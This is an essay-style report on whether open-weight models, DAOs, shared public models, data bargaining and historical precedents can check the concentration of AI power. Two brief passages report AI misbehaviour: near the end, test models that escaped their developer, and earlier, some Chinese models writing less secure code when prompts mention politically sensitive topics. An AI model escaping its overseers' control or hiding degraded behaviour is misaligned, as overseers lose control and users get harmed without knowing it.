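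*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) traces the concentration partly to how founders distribute tokens. Early contributors and investors get an allocation, and users typically receive tokens in proportion to what they invest. Exchanges such as Binance and Coinbase also hold large amounts of tokens, which they have never used to vote but could.

Delegation can concentrate voting power further. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found that as few as one to eight addresses could control between a third and half of the tokens of ENS, a naming service, and Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. Voting power was even more unequal after holders delegated their votes. Addresses don't correspond exactly to people, since an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers and one investor may use several addresses.

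Some of this concentration of voting power comes from rules that members could change. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) compares the tokens of 48 DAOs to classes of company shares, and finds that the ways DAOs grant voting rights contribute to the concentration. But as long as votes are for sale, a frontier company could buy control of a network meant to restrain it. One vote per person would prevent that if the network could tell people apart without collecting their records, which Buterin's passport proofs are meant to allow.

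Anyone can join Bittensor, a network that uses tokens to run AI markets, but joining brings little influence over it. Participants supply models or computing in separate markets called subnets, and validators score their work. A validator's scores count for more if it has staked more tokens, or locked them up as a deposit. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) compares the network with Bitcoin, measuring how closely rewards follow stake and how many wallets would have to collude to control each subnet. It finds that stake and rewards are both considerably concentrated, and that rewards depend much more on stake than on the quality of the work.

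Decentralised networks also make it hard to say who is responsible for harm. According to *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026), every major framework for governing AI assumes a developer, deployer or operator who can be compelled to comply. The paper describes six layers that can be decentralised, from the model and its training to its identity and ownership, and calls the result a "governance vacuum". The DAO studies suggest that the vacuum is often less complete than it looks. If two delegates hold a majority, a court that can identify them has someone to question. Such concentrated control makes the network easier to hold responsible, although it undermines the network's claim to be decentralised.

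### Relying on Chinese developers

Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so people who download them to rely less on American laboratories end up relying partly on China. The two House chairmen's report of November 2026 shows how common this has become in American business. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 pages of that report, says that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one company may download a model many times and another may run a single copy for millions of customers.

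The case studies give more evidence of dependence. An Airbnb assistant built on Qwen handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, told the committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost at once. Anysphere built the flagship model of its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model, so customers could not have consented to the dependence before then.

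The chairmen compare these models to cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, carriers kept buying it, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison works well for the cost of switching but less well for control. According to the chairmen, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash was a paying customer of the Chinese developers or had a business contract with them, and a developer can't shut down a copy running on someone else's machines.

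A copy can still behave badly in ways its owner doesn't notice. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Owning the weights makes such behaviour easier to investigate but doesn't remove it. A bank could compare the code with code from another developer's model, preferably one from a different country.

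Beijing could also stop the supply of new models. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion weights, which would include one the size of Kimi K3, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

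The draft would let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and developers' services. This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which stopped a service but could not have affected copies on other people's machines. If Beijing applied its rules strictly, foreigners could use the best new Chinese models only through such services, without copies of their own, and would lose the independence that makes open weights useful as a counterweight.

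So far Beijing has let developers release the models. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. But The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can stop such releases.

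Before the draft appeared, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government had not settled how to balance openness against control. In July, Xi Jinping called for both openness and security in one speech. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end open releases, because China already monitors its internet so closely that the authorities could probably trace anyone who tried to organise with a model's help. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem more likely to end them. If so, the supply of open models could stop just as they became powerful enough to matter most.

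In Madison's terms, Chinese developers have the means and the motive to weaken American companies' hold on AI. The Chinese government has a motive too, since its State Council wants an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". But neither the developers nor the government has much reason to help anyone restrain the Chinese state. Chinese models are therefore a useful alternative for a hospital that fears another American cut-off, but a journalist who investigates officials in Beijing may not be able to rely on them.

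### Restraining laboratories without rival models

Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *When Decentralization Fails* argues that communities are not better placed than companies or states to run AI in the interests of the people it affects. Cosmos, which runs fellowships for technologists, criticises the Algorithmic Justice League, AI Now and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In its account, these groups want to move authority from companies and regulators to affected communities, replace corporate AI with small community-owned models, and rule out some systems, such as facial recognition.

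The essay traces these ideas to anarchists such as Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and to later critics of technology. Lewis Mumford distinguished tools that people can understand and maintain from large systems that subordinate people to the system itself. Ivan Illich described how a tool can reshape the world until nobody can do without it. Cars, for example, produced cities too spread out to walk across. A government can break up a company that monopolises cars, but it can't easily make such a city walkable again. Illich wanted to cap vehicle speeds at 15 miles per hour so cars wouldn't displace the bicycle.

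Cosmos asks which community should decide, who defines it, and how its members would prevent capture. The people who attend participatory design sessions are usually activists, academics and professional participants rather than a random sample of those affected. Someone would have to pay for the computing, set common standards and settle disputes over data, and Cosmos doubts that communities have the money or legal authority to do this. Cosmos adds that communities relying on small models would forgo public goods that may need large ones, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

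Cosmos would rely instead on existing institutions that each control one part of life. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members consider unsafe. A malpractice insurer could charge doctors more if they ignored professional norms, and a hospital's purchasing officer could refuse to buy a system that failed a professional body's standards. An AI lab would have to satisfy many demanding customers and could not simply capture one regulator.

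This is attractive because nobody has to train a rival model. It could work well in medicine but is weaker elsewhere. Cosmos says that none of these checks needs a legislature to act, but a licensing body can usually stop a doctor from practising only because a legislature gave it that power. A reader commented beneath the essay that taxi drivers might call a self-driving car unsafe when they mainly fear for their jobs. Insurers and doctors also can't do much about an army that wants fewer restrictions on its AI. Cosmos concedes that no number of such institutions can end the concentration of frontier development.

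### What Ostrom found

The essay relies heavily on Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how people manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without privatising them or handing them to the state. Her main book, *Governing the Commons* (1990), mostly supports the essay's account. Ostrom found that some communities had kept such arrangements going for centuries while others had failed. In the arrangements that lasted, users or monitors who answered to them enforced the rules.

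The essay leaves out parts of Ostrom's work that favour the groups it criticises. The first of her eight design principles is clear boundaries, including who has the right to use the resource, so "which community?" is a fair question, but it applies to professional bodies too. Another principle is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. In cancer medicine, oncologists have the expertise, but patients bear most of the consequences. A medical body that excluded patients would fit that principle less well than a community that included them.

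The essay also differs from Ostrom on Valencia's water court, its main example of what she called nested enterprises. It places the court above the local irrigators' associations and says the court sets baseline rules for them. In Ostrom's account, the judges are the elected heads of the canals' associations. They hear cases against individual farmers under the rules of the particular canal. Their authority comes from the farmers, and users of a frontier model have no comparable connection to the people who control it.

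Ostrom's cases are also an imperfect guide to AI. In that book she concentrated on resources within one country, used by between 50 and 15,000 people who depended on them heavily. Water that one farmer uses is unavailable to the next, whereas any number of people can copy a model's weights. The harder problems for a shared model are paying for it and preventing misuse.

Many independent bodies also need some common framework. *Polycentricity*, an article on the tradition Ostrom belongs to, defines polycentricity as many decision centres with limited, autonomous powers under "an overarching set of rules". Cosmos accepts that states must help to set rules for securing frontier weights and for dangerous capabilities. Ostrom similarly thought cities and regions should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty, but she did not think their efforts made one unnecessary.

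The criticised groups can answer some of the essay's objections by pointing to their own work. In 2023 AI Now joined two other organisations in asking governments to enforce existing laws against AI companies and to set simple prohibitions that are hard to evade, so it doesn't want to bypass regulators. DAIR's Data Workers' Inquiry paid workers in Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany to document their own conditions, and in that case the community isn't hard to identify. Cosmos agrees that a content moderator knows things about the work that an American researcher can't.

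Community models already exist. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers contributed, and it decides who may use the data. This shows that a community can govern a useful small model, though not that it could train a frontier model.

Another reply is that professional bodies would only improve how people use products that the same companies still own. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, makes a similar argument about two letters from July 2026. In Scott's view, the open-weights letter would embed AI more deeply in the economy, while *Pacing the Frontier*, in which AI company employees asked for help to slow development, could make the leading companies indispensable to writing the rules. The objection has force, but critics still have to say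 who would pay for an alternative.

### Who pays for a shared model

Suppose ten countries would each gain €100 million from a shared model that costs €500 million to train. Together they would gain €1 billion, so the model is worth building, but none of them would pay for it alone. If they split the cost, each pays €50 million and ends up €50 million better off. A country that refuses to pay while the others go ahead ends up €100 million better off, because it can download the published weights for free. If enough countries refuse to pay for that reason, nobody trains the model.

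The problem disappears if one participant gains enough to pay for everyone. That is roughly how the world gets its best open models now. The chairmen report that leading Chinese developers are absorbing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term viability of the developers' business strategies as uncertain. Foreign users save a great deal of money, but the funders decide what to release and when to stop.

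A consortium could spread both the cost and the control. Its ten members could agree that their pledges take effect only if all of them sign, so a country that refused would get no model. That threat isn't very credible, because nine signatories could go ahead for about €56 million each and still come out €44 million ahead, and the tenth country knows this. The consortium could instead give members the model six months before publishing the weights. That rewards them for paying, but journalists and small countries outside the consortium would always have an older model.

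A levy, such as the tax on AI companies that Sanders and Schneier propose, removes the choice. Brookings expects five American companies' capital spending to exceed $700 billion this year. A levy of 1 percent on $700 billion would raise $7 billion, 14 times what Current AI would have annually if it met its full fundraising target. But the revenue would rise with the companies' spending, giving the government a mild version of the conflict of interest that Sanders and Schneier see in owning shares. The government could also withhold the money from a model that embarrassed it.

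Under a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. It might offer €600 million over several years for services built on any model that reaches a set standard, provided the developer publishes the weights. Taxpayers would pay nothing for a failure, and the government would not have to run a laboratory. But a developer would have to raise the money for training first, which favours companies that are already rich. Other countries could also download the model for free.

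The three remedies can work together. A levy would stop companies in one country from leaving others to pay, a consortium could divide the cost among governments, and a purchase commitment would make developers compete for the money. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, which needs no foreign partners and so might start sooner than a consortium. The initiative would give the world an alternative to Chinese models, but it would be subject to the same government that cut off Fable 5.

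### Bargaining over data

People who supply training data could restrain AI companies without building a model. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and others pool their data and negotiate through representatives they trust. The representatives could ask for payment, reports on how a company uses the data, or limits on what it does with the resulting models.

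The argument starts from the fact that competition pushes a product's price towards the cost of producing one more unit, which for information is close to zero. Producers of information have therefore relied on copyright, secrecy, public funding or market power to earn a return. AI weakens some of that protection by making it much easier to extract value from whatever people publish. Whoever has the most capital to act on the information gains most, and everyone else has less reason to produce more of it.

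Like the steelworkers in Galbraith's account, producers could get more by bargaining together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company loses only €1,000 if one newspaper withholds its archive, because a thousand others cover the same events, but loses €50 million if all of them do. Negotiating separately, the newspapers could get at most about €1 million between them. As a group, they could ask for up to €50 million.

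Competition law is the first obstacle, since it may treat such a group as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to issue a "safe harbor", a rule confirming that these ventures are lawful. Producers would also need to stop companies from collecting their data without asking, and they would need tools to estimate what it is worth. Some data could instead go to auditors, who can test a model properly with information it was not trained on. This becomes harder if AI companies own nearly all the data.

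The proposal conflicts with some arguments for openness. Vincent and colleagues argue that making everything public mainly helps those with the capital to exploit it. Amodei makes a similar argument about open weights and chips. But if every developer had to pay for data, Google could afford it more easily than the Apertus team. To avoid this, Vincent and colleagues suggest a shared pool of data under a free licence that excludes only the market leaders. A public laboratory could then train on the pool for free, while a frontier company would have to negotiate.

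Free-riding would threaten the bargaining group too. A newspaper could leave and sell its archive cheaply while the others held out for more. Withholding data now would also not affect models already trained on it. A successful group would acquire power, which it could misuse. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that collective action could produce a "labor cartel" that harms the market, and a representative who negotiates for millions of people could favour the largest publishers. The members would need to be able to dismiss that representative, and the freelance writers among them would need enough votes to influence the decision.

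## What earlier technologies show

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell expected despotism in ages when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but thought "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. Battleships and bombers strengthened the state, while the musket, which people could make almost anywhere, helped the American and French revolutions succeed. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put the combined cost of the bomb and nine days of war at $2 billion. Orwell thought only three or four countries could build the bomb, and feared that two or three super-states would divide the world between them.

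Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which puts it in the same class as the battleship. A downloaded model is harder to classify. Copying one costs almost nothing, a small one runs on a phone, and a parliament could easily afford to run a large one, but very few developers can make a strong one. The closest match in the essay is probably the breech-loading rifle, which was too complex for a village workshop to make but which rebels could nearly always get. However, scores of countries made rifles, while most of the strongest open models come from a handful of Chinese companies.

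Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and a government with a better model and a hundred times as many chips may well have an answer. He also wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, it might have returned the world to barbarism or ended the centralised police state. The dispute over open weights is largely about which of these outcomes to expect.

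Orwell's rule has a mixed record. As he predicted, few states got the bomb, but he also expected it to make the outlook for subject peoples even more hopeless, and most of Europe's colonies became independent within thirty years. Britain had also widened the vote while it owned one of the world's largest battleship fleets. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) adds that he did not foresee what would happen when one of the super-states collapsed. The cost of a technology affects who can own it, but laws, rivals and customers also affect what its owners can do with it.

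### Encryption in the 1990s

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) did most of the advanced cryptography in the United States, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets anyone lock a message with a public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can open it. Philip Zimmermann built this kind of encryption into Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program he gave away in 1991. He needed little more than his own time to make it, but he faced a three-year criminal investigation, which ended without charges.

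In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, which would release both halves when investigators had legal authority. Adoption was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough devices containing the chip to make it the standard. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could block police access and keep the encryption.

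The government also treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules, and usually refused licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. Lengthening the key adds almost no work for the user, but it soon makes trying every key impossible for any government.

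A broad coalition usually gets the credit for what followed. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how privacy groups, cryptographers, companies and politicians of both parties campaigned together. Only two of 320 public comments on the Clipper chip supported it. A 1998 study projected that export controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. In September 1999 the White House removed nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products.

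Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, doubt that PGP or the courts had much to do with the government's retreat. They interviewed eleven people who had taken part in the dispute and concluded that the technology industry's fear of losing foreign sales most likely ended the policy of holding copies of keys. PGP was too difficult for most people to use. Judges had begun to rule that computer code was protected speech, but a co-chair of the president's encryption committee said that its policy papers never mentioned those cases. One former NSA official disagreed and credited the courts and public anger over privacy. Eleven people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier can't settle the matter, but there is separate evidence of foreign competition. In 1993 a trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones.

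Industry's support was also conditional. In 1996 the government offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products if they promised to develop a way of recovering keys, and more than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to work on it. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had examined very closely the companies' claim that foreigners would refuse such products.

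Ordinary people got strong encryption, and online banking and medical records now depend on it. But the NSA looked for ways around it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe programmes to collect data from technology companies' systems and to plant weaknesses in commercial encryption products.

The political lessons of encryption apply to AI fairly well. In July 2026, companies with money at stake helped to stop restrictions on Chinese open models, and foreign alternatives again made American controls look self-defeating. The mathematics is different, because a few extra bits in a key protect a message from a government's computers, but no similarly small change makes a small model safe from a much larger one. Strong encryption also mainly lets people refuse access to their own data, whereas someone could use a strong AI model to attack others.

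### The Tennessee Valley Authority

In the early 1930s, private holding companies owned more than three-quarters of American generating capacity. Franklin Roosevelt accused them of overcharging. In his *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities*, Roosevelt (1932) argued that a community able to vote for its own electricity service would usually get good service and low rates without having to build one, because a private company would behave better if its customers could leave.

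In May 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt signed the law that created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation that would control floods, improve navigation and sell cheap power. He also wanted its prices to be a "yardstick" that showed the public what electricity really cost. American Heritage describes how much the word alarmed opponents, who suspected socialism. Dean Ball raised a similar fear in 2026 when he warned of "AI communism".

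The TVA's prices were hard to use as a yardstick for private utilities. Its dams controlled floods and helped shipping as well as generating power, so somebody had to decide how much of their cost to charge to electricity customers. If a dam cost $100 million, charging customers for $40 million rather than $80 million would halve the construction cost in their bills without changing what the dam cost to build. The TVA also had access to federal money and did not pay the same taxes as private utilities. Financial History (2022) calls the yardstick "controversial and unworkable", but reports that private utilities in neighbouring areas followed the TVA in cutting prices.

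Electricity was getting cheaper across the country, so the TVA may not have caused those cuts. Emmons (1997) offers stronger evidence from utilities in cities of at least 50,000 people in 1930 and 1942. It finds that regulation, public ownership and competition each reduced prices. *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition* (Emmons, 1993) finds that Roosevelt's policy of encouraging competition did better than the traditional approach of regulating each utility as a natural monopoly. Neither study isolates the effect of the yardstick.

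Scholars also disagree about the wider benefits. *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development* (Kitchens, 2014) compares counties between 1929 and 1955 and finds that the TVA had little effect on economic growth in the South. Kitchens attributes this partly to the contracts the TVA signed to expand. Public competition probably made electricity cheaper, but that may not have transformed the region.

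The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) needed a lot of public money at first, including its share of the roughly $79 million that it and local governments paid in 1939 for a private utility's Tennessee business. But it also earned money by selling electricity. Its revenue almost tripled to $15.1 million in fiscal 1940, the first year without legal challenges to its existence, and its power business has largely paid for itself since 1959. A developer that gives away its model's weights has no such income.

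The Tennessee Valley Authority's success created another problem. *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley* (Neuburger, 2024) describes how the agency, which was meant to counter the "power trust", replaced the private utilities in its region and became a monopoly itself. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) judges its record mixed, though in some ways it supplies cheaper and cleaner power than its private peers. A joint frontier laboratory that bought up its members' AI companies could also become a monopoly.

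A public AI model would be an even less reliable yardstick for prices than a dam. If researchers train it on a supercomputer that the state bought for other science, its true cost depends on accounting, as a dam's does. Prices are also harder to compare, because AI models differ in quality, while a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it. A company that charges ten times as much as a public AI service can say that its model is better, and for difficult work that will often be true.

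### Galileo

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, which left users with errors of up to about 100 metres. European governments feared that the United States might do this again in a crisis or switch the signal off over a region. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned in 2001 that Europe would become a vassal of the United States without its own system. EU transport ministers approved Galileo, a civilian-run alternative, in March 2002.

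In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, wrote to NATO governments, objecting that Galileo might interfere with a planned military GPS signal. Under a 2004 settlement, Europe got its own system but gave up some of the independence it had wanted. The EU moved its secure signal to a different part of the band so that American forces could jam Galileo in a war without jamming their own signal, and both sides agreed to make their civilian signals work together.

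Galileo was also late and expensive. Early estimates were that building it would cost a little over €3 billion, and private investors were supposed to pay much of that. Their consortium collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the full cost. The first services began in December 2016, eight years behind schedule, by which time the expected cost had risen to about €10 billion. Although Galileo was meant to protect the EU against dependence on the United States, in 2024 the EU launched four of its satellites on rockets from SpaceX, an American company, because its own new rocket was delayed and Russian ones were no longer available.

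Most new phones now use both GPS and Galileo. In 2007 the US government announced that its next generation of satellites would be unable to blur the civilian signal. Galileo may have encouraged that decision, but President Clinton had already promised in 1996 to end the blurring within ten years. Galileo has never been tested as a backup during an American cut-off of GPS. The clearest test of having two systems came in July 2019, when Galileo failed for about six days and most users noticed nothing because their phones still had GPS.

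Britain's experience with Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is a warning for the middle powers that might build a frontier model together. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost full access to its secure signal for governments when it left the EU. Ministers considered building a British alternative, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, but abandoned the idea in 2020.

Galileo was useful despite being late because a satellite launched in 2016 can still guide drivers, whereas a frontier model that arrived eight years late would be useless. Leicht also estimates that a joint frontier project would cost $500 billion over four years, more than forty times what Galileo had cost over the fifteen years before it opened. Galileo is better evidence for a modest fall-back, such as a maintained open model on European chips, than for an attempt to match the frontier.

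### The human genome

Public laboratories started sequencing the human genome in 1990 and expected to finish by 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome in three years and sell access to the results. The public project then planned to publish a rough draft early and finish by 2003. Its laboratories already followed the Bermuda rules of 1996, which required them to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped, and the public project finished in April 2003. It cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, while Celera spent roughly $300 million.

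Between 2001 and 2003, Celera held contractual rights over the genes only it had sequenced. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to sell a product had to negotiate a licence. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, cites reports that drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the database. The companies knew all the genes would be free by 2003, but Celera's founder, Craig Venter, said "they didn't want to wait". AI customers make a similar choice when they pay for a closed model that open ones will probably match within months.

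Williams measured how the restrictions affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, Celera had held 1,682. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of Celera's genes were being used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

That comparison could be unfair, because public laboratories had first targeted genes with known medical value, which left Celera with less promising ones. So Williams also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict the year in which it was re-sequenced. Scientists' knowledge of the genes freed in 2003 stayed about a year behind their knowledge of those freed in 2002. Using several methods, Williams found that the restrictions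 reduced later research and product development by around 20 to 30 percent.

This is the best measurement in any of the five cases, and it suggests that even a short period of restricted access can do lasting harm. Williams says explicitly that the study does not judge Celera's overall effect, so it does not show that the world would have been better off without the company. Many observers credit Celera with speeding up a slow public project, which in turn kept the genome from becoming a private product.

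The study mentions buyouts, in which a government pays the owner of an invention to put it in the public domain, and this remedy could apply to AI. A government could buy the weights of a closed model a year after release and publish them, if tests showed publication was safe. The company would be paid for its work, and researchers could study and adapt a model that had recently been at the frontier.

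But the public project had a fixed target. Once its scientists had sequenced a gene, the job was done, and their version was as good as Celera's. A public AI developer that catches up with today's best model has to catch up again within months. Customers also can't inspect a closed model as they could Celera's database, so the harm to follow-on research might be larger or smaller than 20 to 30 percent.

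### Nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union dominated the early nuclear age. France decided to build its own weapons partly because American pressure had forced it and Britain to abandon their invasion of Egypt in 1956. It also doubted that the United States would risk New York to defend Paris. France tested a bomb in 1960, and in the late 1960s its nuclear force took roughly half of French spending on military equipment. It left NATO's integrated command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance, which let it disagree with the United States more freely while keeping American protection.

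The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that an independent nuclear force reduces a weaker state's dependence on stronger ones "without eliminating it". He also argued that middle-sized states could not become a great power by pooling their weapons, because no government would let another decide whether to start a nuclear war, and because several small forces don't add up to one large one. The second objection is much weaker for AI, since a joint project can give every member a complete copy of the same model. The first objection could still apply if members had to agree before anyone used the model.

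Waltz also draws on a distinction between weapons used mainly against others of the same type and weapons used against other targets. The British battleship Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because it could outgun them. A better American missile does not make an old French one useless, since the old one can still destroy a city. AI resembles battleships when one model attacks a network that another defends. It resembles missiles when an auditor uses a model to read last year's contracts, because the model can still do that after better ones appear.

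Governments mostly tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that had tested one before 1967 could keep their weapons while they negotiated towards disarmament. Other members gave up the right to build them, and in return could use civilian nuclear technology under inspection. France, which disliked the superpowers' control of the arrangement, joined only in 1992. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today.

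The treaty probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but Waltz thought American policy mattered less than people assumed. By 1981 more than forty countries reportedly could have built a bomb, and most had chosen not to, often because they felt safe enough without one. Waltz argued that gradual spread was better than no spread or rapid spread, because the fear of retaliation makes nuclear states extremely cautious.

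Scott Sagan disagreed with Waltz in their joint book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz and Sagan). Sagan argued that armed forces are organisations with their own routines and interests, and that new nuclear states lack adequate controls over their weapons, so a war could begin by accident. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon* accuses the book of "rationalist fallacies". Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because a single disaster would prove Sagan right and Waltz wrong.

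No two states have fought a nuclear war since 1945, as Waltz expected, but eighty years without one is weak evidence about a danger that might strike once in several centuries. Even if he was right about states, his argument would be a poor defence of open weights. He wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly so that each new owner had time to learn caution, but thousands of people can download a model on the day of its release. Deterrence also requires an identifiable attacker with something to lose, such as a government whose cities can be threatened, and a criminal with a downloaded model may never be identified. His argument fits a few rival national laboratories much better, although Sagan's worry about accidents applies to them too, as OpenAI's escaped test models showed.

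### Conditions that helped a counterweight work

Five chosen cases can't prove a rule, especially when most are famous because they produced results. Few people remember Quaero, a search engine that France and Germany announced in 2005 as a rival to Google's and stopped building together within two years. A fair sample would include many more projects like it. The five cases can still suggest what to look for.

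Earlier checks on concentrated power worked better when the companies that held it needed customers who could go elsewhere. American software companies feared losing foreign buyers, and private utilities feared losing towns to public power. This is partly true of AI, because American laboratories want foreign business and Chinese models give buyers an alternative. But a government that uses AI against its own citizens does not depend on them as customers, so only courts, elections and the people who carry out its orders can restrain it.

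An alternative also had to stay useful even if it was second-best. Europe could wait for Galileo, and France's missiles did not have to match America's. Open models are useful enough for most office work and for reading public records, but not for tasks where one model has to defeat another.

The earlier technologies also needed someone to keep paying after the initial enthusiasm passed. The TVA earned money by selling electricity, and the EU funded Galileo after its investors left. AI mostly lacks such lasting funding. Chinese developers and chip sellers pay for the best open models for their own reasons, and today's public AI projects can't afford to take their place. Even if they could, they would have to replace frontier models far more often than dams or satellites need replacing.

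AI is furthest from meeting the condition that the counterweight must control its own essential supplies. Zimmermann needed only a computer, and France built its own reactors and bombs. Nearly everyone who wants to train or run a strong model needs chips from Nvidia and TSMC, and the US government has already restricted who may buy them.

Finally, how widely governments could share a technology depended on how much harm people could do with it. Cheap electricity, a satellite signal and a public gene sequence gave their users little power to hurt anyone, so governments could let everyone have them. Nuclear bombs were dangerous, but inspectors could track the uranium and plutonium needed to make them. A published AI model may be harmless for most purposes and dangerous for a few, and inspectors cannot track its copies.
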